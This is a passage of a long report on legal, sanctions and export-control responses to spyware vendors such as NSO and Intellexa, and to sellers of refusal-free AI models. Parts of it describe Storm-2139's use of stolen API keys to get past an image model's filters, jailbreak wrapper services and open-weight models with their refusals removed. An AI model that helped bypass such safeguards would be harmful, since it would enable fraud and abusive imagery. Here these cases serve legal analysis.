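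Lord Leggatt disagreed. He thought an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, even if the effects appear in Britain a moment later. He also argued that no country's practice supported such a wide exception to immunity, so the majority's reading put Britain in breach of international law. The majority thought its reading had a reasonable legal basis, and pointed out that the Act, unlike the European treaty behind it, does not require the person responsible to be in the country.

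The judges decided only that the case could go ahead, and they assumed the activists' account was true for that purpose. Shehabi and Mohammed still have to prove that Bahrain was responsible and that the spyware harmed them. The exception covers only injury, death or damage to property, so a person who suffered only a loss of privacy might have no claim.

Victims can win substantial sums by suing the governments that spied on them. Berger cites a Guardian report that a court ordered Saudi Arabia in January 2026 to pay £3 million to Ghanem al-Masarir, a dissident in London, for spying on him with Pegasus. That is roughly as much as NSO owes WhatsApp for the whole 2019 attack. Al-Masarir may have difficulty collecting the money, since British law protects most of a foreign state's property from seizure.

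The Dada and Shehabi cases raise almost the same question: where does hacking happen when the attacker, the server and the victim are in different countries? In Shehabi, the British judges focused on where the victim's computer was. That approach helps exiles, whom their former governments often target, but not people like Dada's colleagues who stay in the country where they work.

### The Greek trial

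Criminal prosecutors do not face all of these obstacles. They can bring charges where the victims live, and the state pays for the case. The Greek case arose from the 2022 Predator scandal and concerned 87 targets.

On 26 February 2026 a court in Athens convicted four people:

- Tal Dilian, Intellexa's founder
- Sara Hamou, his former wife and business partner
- Felix Bitzios, an Intellexa executive
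- Yiannis Lavranos, whose Greek security firm bought Predator

A Greek court found the spyware executives guilty of illegally accessing information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data systems. It sentenced each to 126 years, but Greek law capped the time they would serve at eight years because the offences were misdemeanours, according to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty*. The court suspended the sentences until the appeals are over.

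A Greek court convicted Intellexa founder Tal Dilian and three others in a wiretapping scandal. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said that no court had previously convicted a mercenary spyware executive and sentenced them to prison, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*. Dilian told ICIJ that the verdict contradicted the evidence and that he was a scapegoat. He planned to appeal. The US Treasury had already sanctioned three of the four people convicted.

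His complaint has some merit, whatever the appeal decides about his guilt. In 2024, prosecutors at Greece's Supreme Court cleared government agencies and officials, although a European Parliament investigation had found evidence of their involvement. The spyware's suppliers have therefore faced trial, but the people who ordered its use have not. However, the Athens court sent the file back to prosecutors to consider more serious charges, including espionage, and the new investigation could reach other people.

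### What the cases changed

The most lasting gain from these cases has been disclosure. The WhatsApp lawsuit forced NSO's executives to testify under oath and made the company's manuals public. An appeals court could still cut the damages or lift the injunction, but it could not make the published testimony secret again. Victims' lawsuits have revealed far less, because most ended before NSO had to hand over any evidence.

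The financial cost to NSO is small. The $4.4 million judgment is less than two-thirds of the price of one standard European system and equals about two weeks of the company's spending at the rate reported for 2024. The jury's award would have equaled nearly 17 months of spending. NSO also has legal fees, but it has kept operating through seven years of litigation.

The nine-to-one ratio will probably keep such judgments small, because it ties punitive damages to the platform's losses. A company that detects an attack quickly and fixes the flaw cheaply can therefore win little. If WhatsApp had lost $10 million, the same ratio would have allowed $90 million in punitive damages for the same attack. The ratio also leaves out the harm to the people whose phones NSO infected, because they were not plaintiffs.

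The Greek convictions may worry executives more than any of these sums, because investors can cover a company's fine but executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. How much the convictions deter others depends on the appeal and on whether prosecutors elsewhere will bring similar cases. In many countries that buy spyware, that would mean investigating the government's own agencies. The Bahrain ruling is more likely to deter customers, though only those that attack people in Britain.

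It is harder to show that any vendor has changed its conduct. NSO created an anonymous WhatsApp account in 2024 while WhatsApp was suing it, and WhatsApp's allegations from 2026 remain unproven. Scott-Railton called the injunction a huge competitive disadvantage for NSO, which is plausible because customers want access to WhatsApp users and rival vendors face no similar order. But NSO has known since October that WhatsApp may have to reveal how it detects attacks before a court will punish a breach of the injunction.

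## What the law can do to a seller of unrestricted models

NSO told American courts that it shared its government customers' immunity. Sellers of unrestricted AI models can't make that argument, because most of their customers are private individuals. But many sellers are anonymous, and neither American nor British law generally makes it a crime to sell an AI model just because it refuses no requests. A prosecutor or plaintiff usually has to connect the seller with something illegal, such as a customer's hacking, a stolen account or a forbidden kind of image.

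| Seller | Most relevant law | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Forum seller who advertises to criminals | conspiracy, aiding a crime | the seller meant to help commit crimes |
| Reseller using stolen accounts | computer-crime law | the seller entered the service without permission |
| Wrapper service with its own paid account | contract with the AI company | the seller broke the terms |
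| Seller of a tool for fake nude images, in Britain | *Crime and Policing Act 2026* | a reasonable person would think the tool was for that use |
| Registered company selling an altered open-weight model | conspiracy, negligence | intent, or a failure to take reasonable care |

### Sellers who advertise to criminals

Under American law, a conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, usually followed by some step towards it. A person who aids a crime is also guilty of it if they meant it to succeed. Intent is normally the hardest part to prove, but a seller who advertises to criminals supplies much of the evidence.

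The Virtualine case shows how prosecutors use such advertising. Virtualine is a "bulletproof" hosting company, which rents out servers and ignores complaints about how customers use them. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), the company told a forum user in 2024 that it allowed "all illegal/black hat activities" except terrorism and material involving children. It later boasted on another forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". A seller who advertises a model for fraud on a hacking forum leaves the same kind of record.

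An advertisement doesn't prove that anyone committed a crime with the product. To convict a seller of aiding a crime, American prosecutors must show that the crime occurred and link it to the seller. That link is hard to find when buyers pay in cryptocurrency under false names.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking, even if no attack follows. The maximum sentence is two years. Under the Fraud Act 2006, supplying something knowing that it was designed for fraud carries up to ten years in prison. Selling a product called FraudGPT would be an obvious case for a Fraud Act charge. No British court appears to have applied either offence to a language model.

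Courts have punished people who sell other criminal tools. In February 2026, an Egyptian court imposed prison sentences of two to three years and fines of about $30,000 on members of a group that sold phishing kits, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. Phishing kits copy a real login page to steal passwords, so their sellers can hardly claim an innocent purpose. The wording of the advertisement matters more when the product is a general-purpose model, because its seller can make that claim.

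### Storm-2139 and the resale of mainstream models

In late July 2024 Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' stolen API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a long password that software sends with every request to a paid service. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group behind this, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, let people without technical skill use OpenAI's image generator through the stolen keys. Its users made thousands of harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

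Microsoft sued in Virginia in December 2024, before it knew the defendants' names. The court kept the complaint sealed until mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. By then a judge had authorised the company to seize a website it considered central to the scheme, as Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records. In February 2025 Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified a suspect in Illinois, but dropped its claims against that person to avoid complicating any criminal case.

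The complaint combined several laws:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the defendants had entered Microsoft's computers with stolen keys and caused losses of more than $5,000 in a year.
- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Microsoft argued that its filtering software is itself such a work.
- The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which allows lawsuits against members of a group that commits a pattern of crimes.
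- Trademark law, and Virginia's laws on trespass and interference with contracts.

The copyright argument could matter most to other AI companies. If courts accept it, bypassing a hosted model's filters could be illegal even for someone with a legitimate account. The argument would not obviously cover refusal training, which is part of the model rather than a separate control on access to it.

Microsoft also had to show that a court in Virginia had jurisdiction over defendants living in Asia and Europe. It pointed out that they had chosen web addresses ending in .org and .net, which are managed by companies in Reston, Virginia, and had used an Amazon server in the same state. This is a stronger argument than the one an American judge first rejected in Alhathloul's case against DarkMatter, because in that case Apple, rather than the defendants, had chosen where the servers were.

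Microsoft reports seizing the domains the group used to sell access and cutting off its revenue, but mentions no damages, arrests or final judgment. The same page lists arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so Microsoft would probably have reported them here if there had been any. The lawsuit stopped a service and identified some of its developers within a few months, which is fast compared with WhatsApp's seven years in court against NSO.

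The computer-crime claim was unusually simple because the keys were stolen, but many resellers instead open accounts in bulk under false names. In a similar lawsuit described in internetcases' *Computer Crime*, Microsoft accused two people of creating more than 580 fraudulent accounts to obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy, and of selling the certificates to criminals. Microsoft's claims included computer fraud, racketeering and breach of contract.

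A wrapper service that pays for its own account is harder to sue for hacking. The terms for Grok, the model behind most of Kriminal.ai's answers, forbid jailbreaking and reselling, so its developer could close the account and claim damages for breach of contract. But breaking a contract is not necessarily a computer crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was allowed to use the database. A jailbreaker with a paid account can make a similar argument. The ruling against NSO weakens that argument, since Judge Hamilton found the company liable for going beyond its permitted use of WhatsApp. But NSO had also used WhatsApp to break into other people's phones.

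The AI company has a stronger legal case against the operator once it closes the account and tells the operator to stay away. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a firm broke the hacking law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after such a warning. No court appears to have decided whether jailbreaking a model through a valid account breaks that law by itself.

None of this applies to a seller who alters an open-weight model, because the developer has already released the weights and has no account to close. At most, the developer can enforce the model's licence, and many open licences put few limits on use.

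### Laws against the tool itself

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, contains two offences of supplying certain AI tools, whatever the customer does with them.

The first offence, in force since 29 June 2026 under section 99 of the Act, is making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool for creating fake nude or sexual images of people. The maximum sentence is three years. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the seller was supplying the tool for that use, but they don't have to prove what the seller intended. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) presented the offence to the House of Lords as a ban on "nudification tools". The Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

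The definition covers programs, electronic information and services, so it can include a downloadable model as well as a website. British nationals and companies can also commit the offence abroad, and directors who agree to it are guilty along with the company. Hosting companies are protected if they did not know what a customer had stored and removed it promptly once they found out.

A seller has a defence if it can prove that it "took all reasonable steps" to stop people from making images without the subject's consent. This gives British sellers of image tools a legal reason to check their customers and limit what the tools will produce, whereas NSO's vetting promises were largely its own policy. The Act doesn't define reasonable steps, and no seller's defence appears to have reached a court yet.

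The second offence, in section 72 of the Act, covers AI tools made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. It also punishes possession and carries up to five years in prison. It has no defence of reasonable steps, but people accused of possessing or supplying a tool can try to prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. In late August 2026 the official text still marked the offence as prospective, meaning it was not yet in force. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a separate power to let approved organisations possess such tools to test them.

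These laws let prosecutors act without finding a crime by a customer, but only against tools with a recognisable purpose. A prosecutor could use a website's name and examples to show that it exists to make fake nude images. An altered general-purpose model is harder to classify, because the same file can be used to write fiction, software or abuse.

Britain also punishes the users. On 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force an offence of creating fake intimate images of adults or asking someone else to. But IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), an article by an outside contributor, reports that several cases involving images made with Grok stalled because police could not identify suspects, get data from the social network X or pursue people abroad. Because one website serves many users, prosecuting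 its operator may prevent more abuse than prosecuting users one at a time.

American law mostly targets publication. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Lawmakers have less freedom to ban the images themselves. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic child abuse images made without a real child because it also covered lawful speech, although obscene images remain illegal. Britain has no equivalent constitutional limit, and *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) argues that a more recent American decision would fail in a British court.

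### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the suppliers of general-purpose models before anyone misuses the models. De Gregorio (2025) explains in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that these suppliers have transparency duties. If a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", judged by its abilities or the computing power used to train it, the supplier must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, and protect it from theft. The Act applies whenever someone makes a model available in the EU, for example by publishing it on Hugging Face, so a seller can't avoid it by being based outside the EU.

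Companies that alter someone else's model fit this scheme badly. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power compared with training it and does not make the model more capable, so neither measure of systemic risk captures the change that makes the model more dangerous. If regulators held the seller of an altered model to the full duties, the seller would have to reduce the risks of a product whose selling point is that its protections have been removed.

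The Act also exempts free and open-source models from most duties unless they pose a systemic risk. De Gregorio points out that "open-source" is ambiguous here. Most open-weight models don't qualify under a strict reading, which requires publishing the training data, but a loose reading could let risky models escape scrutiny. De Gregorio also considers it technically infeasible to make the original developers prevent later changes, and would rather control specific dangerous abilities than whole models. One such ability is reliably writing exploits.

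Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine suppliers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a small seller's maximum fine could be many times its annual income. A registered company would have to take that risk seriously, but the anonymous seller of Luciferus probably would not.

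### What the 2026 seizures reached

American authorities made several seizures in autumn 2026, nearly all of web addresses. In September the Manhattan District Attorney seized the domains of 12 deepfake sites with videos of more than 1,200 people (Bradbury, 2026, *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*). At least one of the sites let users create their own videos, so the operation reached a seller of an AI tool as well as publishers.

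In October the FBI seized two sites that sold child abuse material, some of it AI-generated, by serving a warrant on VeriSign, the Virginia company that manages the sites' addresses (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*). French police arrested a 25-year-old suspected of running them. The investigation had taken about two years. The operators had posted disclaimers rejecting child pornography, but these did not protect them. A model seller's "for research only" notice is unlikely to help either if the seller's other advertising contradicts it.

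The seizure of Virtualine's domain was announced later that month. Officials in Germany, Canada and Australia had warned the company about abuse images on a customer's server, but it had kept hosting them. The Department of Justice said that Virtualine was still hosting another website for the same customer. Seizing a domain removes the address that customers type, but the servers may keep running. Virtualine had advertised a plan for moving a customer's servers to an unconnected shell company after a police request.

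Bradbury likewise warns that deepfake operators can move quickly to new infrastructure. San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 deepfake sites in August 2024 and got ten of them taken offline or blocked in California. Seizures also work only if the seller has something to seize. WormGPT 4 has a Telegram channel, but an altered model that thousands of people have downloaded isn't held in any one place.

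Sustained pressure can achieve more than a single seizure. Storm-1152, a Vietnamese group, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft estimates that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it seized the group's infrastructure. Resellers of mainstream models need a steady supply of accounts, so this kind of action could raise their costs. It would not affect sellers who run their own copies of a model.

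### A hard case: the registered company

Suppose a company registered in California removes the refusals from an open-weight model and sells access to it for security testing. It has 2,000 customers, and its terms forbid attacks on systems they don't have permission to test. One customer uses the model to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital's computers. Can the law hold the company responsible?

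Prosecutors would first have to address what the company knew. It must have realised that some customers might be criminals, but American courts usually require more. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that firms selling sugar to illegal distillers did not join a conspiracy merely by knowing what the sugar was for. Three years later it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had supplied a country doctor with huge quantities of morphine. In that case, the drug was restricted, the company had encouraged the sales, and federal officials had warned it.

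The company would compare its model to sugar, because most customers buy it for lawful work, while prosecutors would compare it to morphine, because customers pay for a model that will help with attacks. No court appears to have decided which comparison fits. The closest recent rulings favour the company. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court found that social networks had not aided a terrorist attack by letting the group behind it use their ordinary services. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers aided traffickers by supplying dealers who sold to them.

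The case would be different if a security researcher had emailed the company six weeks earlier with evidence that this customer was writing ransomware, and the company had left the account open. Prosecutors could then argue that it knowingly helped one particular criminal, which is much closer to the morphine case. The company couldn't safely avoid this by deleting its logs, since American courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning an obvious fact as if they knew it. A company that sells the model as a download sees less of what its customers do, but it can't withdraw the model after a warning.

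The seller's stronger argument is that it had no criminal intent. Security testers need a model that will write attack code, so selling one doesn't prove a criminal purpose. Unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, became popular with ransomware gangs, and its maker, Fortra, joined Microsoft in a 2023 lawsuit over the servers hosting them. The comparison is imperfect because those gangs used pirated copies, while this customer subscribed. Prosecutors would stress that the company advertised a model without refusals and never checked who was buying it.

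The result could differ in Britain, where the supplier's belief that hacking is likely can be enough for liability. The company probably believes that at least one of its 2,000 customers will misuse the model. It remains uncertain whether such a general belief is enough for a product with this many lawful uses, or whether the supplier must believe it of a particular copy or customer.

The hospital could also sue the company for negligence, where it would not need to prove intent. It would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused the harm. American judges sometimes assess precautions by comparing their cost with the expected loss they prevent. Suppose checking each customer costs $50, or $100,000 in total, and would stop half of all such attacks. If an attack costs a hospital $10 million, the checks are worth their cost once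 the chance of an attack exceeds 2% a year:

0.5 × 2% × $10 million = $100,000

The company would answer that a criminal it turned away could download a similar model for free, so its checks would prevent far fewer than half of the attacks. It would add that a company isn't normally responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. The hospital would reply that this crime was exactly the foreseeable risk the checks were meant to reduce. Nobody knows how courts would settle this. Judges are often reluctant to make software companies pay for purely financial losses to people who aren't their customers, though harm to patients would be a stronger basis for a claim.

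The company's last defence would be the First Amendment. Computer code can count as speech, and security researchers regularly publish code that attackers could use. But in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against websites distributing software that unlocked DVDs, ruling that the government may restrict what a program does even when its code is speech. Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read them as an explanation of anything.

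Whether a model's answers are protected speech is a separate question. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. No higher court has settled the point. Speech that is normally protected can lose that protection when the speaker intends to help someone commit a crime. In 1997 an appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals.

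The company in this example would not concede this. A law banning the sale of all models without refusals would also restrict researchers and writers who intend no harm, so it would face a serious constitutional challenge. Prosecuting the company for ignoring the researcher's warning would have a stronger legal basis, since the court could judge the company's conduct without deciding whether a model is speech.

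## Trade blacklists, financial sanctions and export licences

Governments can act against a spyware vendor without waiting for a victim to sue. They can block its exports, cut it off from suppliers, freeze its money or bar its staff from entry. Export decisions fall to Israel and the European countries where many vendors operate. Since 2021, the United States has relied mostly on its control of technology, banks and visas.

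### What each measure forbids

| Measure | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | selling spyware abroad without permission | vendors in the country that issues the licence | sales from an office in another country |
| Entity List | supplying a firm with American goods or technology without a licence | suppliers anywhere in the world | buying from the firm or investing in it |
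| Treasury sanctions | almost any dealing with a person or firm, whose American assets are frozen | Americans, and anyone whose payment passes through the US | business entirely outside the US, at some risk to the banks involved |
| Visa ban | travel to the United States | the person, and possibly their family | continuing to work for the vendor |

The Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on the Entity List in November 2021, together with a Russian and a Singaporean firm that it accused of trafficking in hacking tools. Officials will normally refuse a licence to supply these companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021). The licence requirement also covers American items that have already left the United States, so a dealer in Germany would need a licence to pass on an American server to NSO. But the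 listing doesn't stop foreign governments from buying Pegasus or Americans from investing in NSO.

In July 2023 the department added four companies in the Intellexa group. Two of them, both called Cytrox, had developed Predator.

Treasury sanctions go much further. The first round, in March 2024, named Tal Dilian, Sara Hamou and five companies. A second, in September, named five more people and one company. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) explains that Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to these people and firms, and generally may not do business with them. Foreign banks that handle their money risk sanctions too.

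The sanctions also cover any company in which blocked people or firms together own at least half. If two people under sanctions start a company and own 30% and 25% of it, Americans may not deal with it from its first day, even though the Treasury has never named it. When Commerce listed Intellexa's companies in 2023, the Entity List covered only the companies it named, so a new company could have bought American equipment for itself until officials noticed it.

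By mid-2024 the State Department had also imposed visa restrictions on 13 unnamed people connected with the spyware trade, according to CyberScoop's *Sanctioned and exposed, Predator spyware maker group has gone awfully quiet*. Julian-Ferdinand Vögele, who tracks Predator for Recorded Future, said that the risk of appearing on such a list could put off recruits, such as researchers who want to be able to send their children to an American university.

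### Export controls since 2013

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. After the Arab Spring, campaigners showed that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to abusive governments. In 2013 the members extended the dual-use list to systems that monitor network traffic and to items related to "intrusion software", the category that covers spyware. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, calls this the first international effort to regulate spyware directly.

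The agreement covers only transfers, so it doesn't limit what a state makes or uses at home. Each member writes and applies its own rules. The European Union adopted the new controls fairly quickly and gave human rights more weight in its 2021 export law reform, but each member state still decides on its own licences.

When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in 2015, companies and security researchers strongly objected that the wording would also cover ordinary defensive work, such as testing a network or reporting a flaw to a software maker. The government withdrew the proposal and went back to the other members, who agreed to exemptions for this work in 2016 and 2017. The United States added the amended controls to its regulations in 2021, eight years after the original agreement. A control on AI models that write attack code would probably face the same objection.

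It is hard to tell how many sales the controls have stopped. Korzak says governments would need to collect and publish figures on licence applications, approvals and refusals before anyone could assess this. The known cases are mostly failures of the controls, because a refused licence leaves no victim for journalists to investigate.

Israel, the home of NSO, Candiru and Paragon, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its export law resembles the arrangement's rules but is less strict on intrusion software. The Israeli defence ministry still has more direct power over NSO than any other authority. It must approve every contract, so it can stop a sale before anyone uses the product, while American officials can only make NSO's business more difficult.

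The ministry has often granted licences. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now points out that Israel has approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*). These approvals don't mean that the licensing system malfunctioned. Korzak explains that export controls traditionally balance the money a country earns from a sale against the risk to security, and that human rights are a recent and contested addition. A government can approve a sale to Saudi Arabia because it wants good relations, regardless of how the Saudi police will use the spyware.

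### Moving to another country

A licence requirement applies to exports from a particular country, so a vendor can look for a country with looser controls. Korzak writes that companies can easily avoid licensing by moving offices and operations, and that some observers call this "jurisdictional arbitrage".

QuaDream did this in part. Its developers stayed in Israel, while its reseller, InReach, was a Cypriot company. In this kind of arrangement, the Cypriot company finds the customer and signs the contract. Israeli officials may then see only a transfer to a business partner in Cyprus, while Cypriot officials must assess a product whose developers they have no power to question.

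InReach was still subject to export controls. Cyprus is the only EU member outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it has to apply the EU's export rules, which include Wassenaar's controls. QuaDream did gain some choice over which government would judge a sale.

The Treasury reports that production of Intellexa's Predator spyware shifted from a Cytrox company in Hungary to another in North Macedonia, which is outside the EU, but it gives no reason. Lower wages could explain the move as well as looser controls could, so it is only weak evidence of evasion.

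American sanctions partly address this problem because they apply to Dilian wherever he registers his next company. In September 2024 a senior official told reporters that the aim was to deny vendors a safe haven "regardless of corporate structures and shell games", CyberScoop reported. But the Treasury first has to discover that Dilian owns the company, and Intellexa's use of hired directors makes that difficult.

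### NSO on the Entity List

On the day it listed NSO, the Commerce Department said it was acting because foreign governments had used the company's spyware against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers, although it did not describe individual cases. People apparently close to NSO have still called the listing "entirely political" and complained that American officials never explained it. After the listing, the Biden administration disclosed that Pegasus had infected the phones of at least 50 American government employees in other countries.

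NSO looked for a buyer, and in 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris held exploratory talks about acquiring its technology, according to The Washington Post's *Pegasus spyware maker rebuffed in efforts to get off trade blacklist* (2025). The administration warned that the deal would create "serious" counterintelligence risks, partly because Israel's control over NSO's contracts might let it see what American agencies were doing with Pegasus, and the talks collapsed.

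NSO was also deep in debt. Its lenders had provided roughly $500 million, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. Since March 2023, its shares had been held by a Luxembourg company owned by Omri Lavie, one of NSO's founders. Yaron Shohat, then the chief executive, testified that NSO lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024.

It is unclear how much of this the Entity List caused. The Washington Post connects NSO's hardship with the listing, which it compares to a scarlet letter because the listing damaged the company's reputation as well as restricting its supplies. But NSO's reputation was also damaged by the Pegasus Project's findings, published in July 2021, four months before the listing, and by Apple's lawsuit, filed in the same month as the listing.

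NSO's own figures, and rough estimates from them, suggest that most of its customers stayed after the listing. It reported only four fewer customers in 2023 than in 2021, and had itself suspended or cut off six in that time. If it spent about $10 million a month in 2024 and lost only $12 million, its income that year was around $108 million. The listing never prevented its government customers from paying NSO, and probably did more to deter suppliers, lenders and potential buyers.

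NSO's sale price supports this view. In October 2025 American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought the company for several tens of millions of dollars. A price of $50 million would be a tenth of what the lenders had put in. Paragon, which was not on the list, had sold for at least $500 million upfront in late 2024. But Paragon also had no large debt and had not just lost a lawsuit to WhatsApp, so the listing explains only part of the difference.

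The Entity List did not stop Americans from buying NSO, because it restricts what people can supply to a company but not who can own it. If the Treasury had sanctioned NSO as it did Intellexa, Simonds's group would have needed special permission to buy the company. The deal did need approval from the export control agency in Israel's defence ministry. According to SC Media, NSO says its headquarters and core operations remain in Israel under the ministry's supervision.

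NSO spent heavily on trying to get off the list. Panagiotopoulos calculates that it paid lobbyists at least $7.6 million between 2020 and 2024, well above the $4.4 million it owes WhatsApp. It tried to meet President Biden's national security adviser and to have the Israeli prime minister raise its case with Biden in 2022, but neither attempt got it removed. In May 2025 NSO's new lobbyists arranged a meeting with the Trump White House, but officials cancelled it when they learned what the company wanted. One official said the White House had no plans to seek NSO's removal.

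To come off the list, a company has to convince four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) that it has stopped the conduct that put it there and no longer poses a significant risk to the United States. But Matthew Borman, who spent more than 20 years on export control policy at Commerce, told The Washington Post that if the administration wanted to accommodate Israel, all four departments would presumably agree. A vendor with a powerful government behind it may therefore not need to meet the formal conditions.

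NSO's prospects then improved. In November 2025 it appointed David Friedman, Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, as chairman. According to Kabri's *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*, NSO executives hoped that American ownership would help to end the listing. Panagiotopoulos suggests that a new American corporate structure could make the listing redundant, since the listing covers only foreign companies.

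Whether an American parent company could get round NSO's listing would depend on where the work is done. The parent can buy American equipment freely, but sending it to NSO's engineers in Israel would still mean supplying a listed firm. To get round the listing completely, the owners would probably have to move the engineers to a different company, which the Commerce Department could then list too.

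NSO still appeared to be on the list in May 2026, when Rep. Summer Lee asked the Commerce Department about the company's links with the administration. *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, 2026) adds that NSO had argued in court that American agencies could be expected to use Pegasus.

### Counting Intellexa's servers

Outsiders can't see Intellexa's financial accounts, so most of the evidence on the sanctions' effects comes from counting its servers. Predator usually infects a phone through a link to a delivery server, which has to be reachable from the public internet. Recorded Future's researchers recognise these servers by how operators register web addresses and set up the machines, and track how many are active over time. They can sometimes follow the traffic from a delivery server through several relays to an internet connection in a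 particular country, which suggests who the customer is.

According to Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Infrastructure Returns Following Exposure and Sanctions* (2024), the number of active Predator servers fell sharply after the French security company Sekoia published a report on them on 2 October 2023. Intellexa or its customers began rebuilding in mid-October, sped up in late November and had finished by early January 2024. In March Recorded Future exposed the new servers too, and operators took most of them down immediately. Vögele told CyberScoop that the number of active servers had dropped from a peak of about 80 to nearly zero.

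The Treasury announced its first sanctions on 5 March, and for some months Intellexa seemed badly hurt. Clément Lecigne, a researcher at Google's Threat Analysis Group, thought the sanctions had done "a bit of harm". He said the firm might have lost a few customers, and that its relations with other companies, including those that sold it exploits, had suffered. This is probably the best evidence that sanctions had an effect that publicity alone would not, because exploit brokers have more reason to fear for their bank accounts than for their reputations. But this was Lecigne's judgement, and he gave no figures.

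Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's security lab, was more cautious. He did not know whether American sanctions made it harder for Intellexa to pay salaries in Europe, or whether the firm still had exploits for the latest phones.

The servers came back, and their number more than doubled between 1 June and 1 August 2024. Operators had started registering new web addresses in January, before the March report. Many of the servers were apparently for a customer in Angola. Recorded Future also found a customer in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that it had not reported before. The Treasury imposed its second round of sanctions on 16 September 2024, and officials said that Intellexa had continued to sell spyware after the first.

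Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025) reported another Predator customer, in Mozambique. The operator became active in the first half of 2024, around the time of the first sanctions, and was still communicating with its servers in late June 2025. If it was a new customer, at least one government started using Predator while Intellexa was on an American blacklist.

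In December 2025, Recorded Future reported that it had seen fewer Predator servers that year than in 2024. Customers in Egypt, Trinidad and Tobago, and Botswana had stopped showing activity between March and June, while those in Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Angola and Mongolia were still active.

### What the counts can and can't show

Recorded Future gives three possible reasons for the 2024 decline: public exposure, sanctions and other political pressure, and the rising cost of exploits. Operators dismantled their servers straight after Recorded Future's March report, and according to CyberScoop, the Treasury imposed sanctions after that, so the sanctions can't have caused most of the initial collapse. They could still have slowed the recovery.

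One way to test this is to compare how long rebuilding took after different exposures. Ó Cearbhaill recalled that NSO shut down its servers within hours of a 2018 report on them and took two months to begin replacing them at scale.

| Exposure | Treasury sanctions at the time | Time until rebuilding gathered pace |
|---|---|---|
| NSO, 2018 | none | about 2 months |
| Intellexa, October 2023 | none | 6 to 8 weeks |
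| Intellexa, March 2024 | yes | about 3 months |

Intellexa took longer the second time, as one would expect if sanctions had driven away suppliers and staff. But the difference is only about a month, and there are only three cases. Intellexa also added another layer of relay servers during 2024 to hide its customers, which would have taken time even without sanctions.

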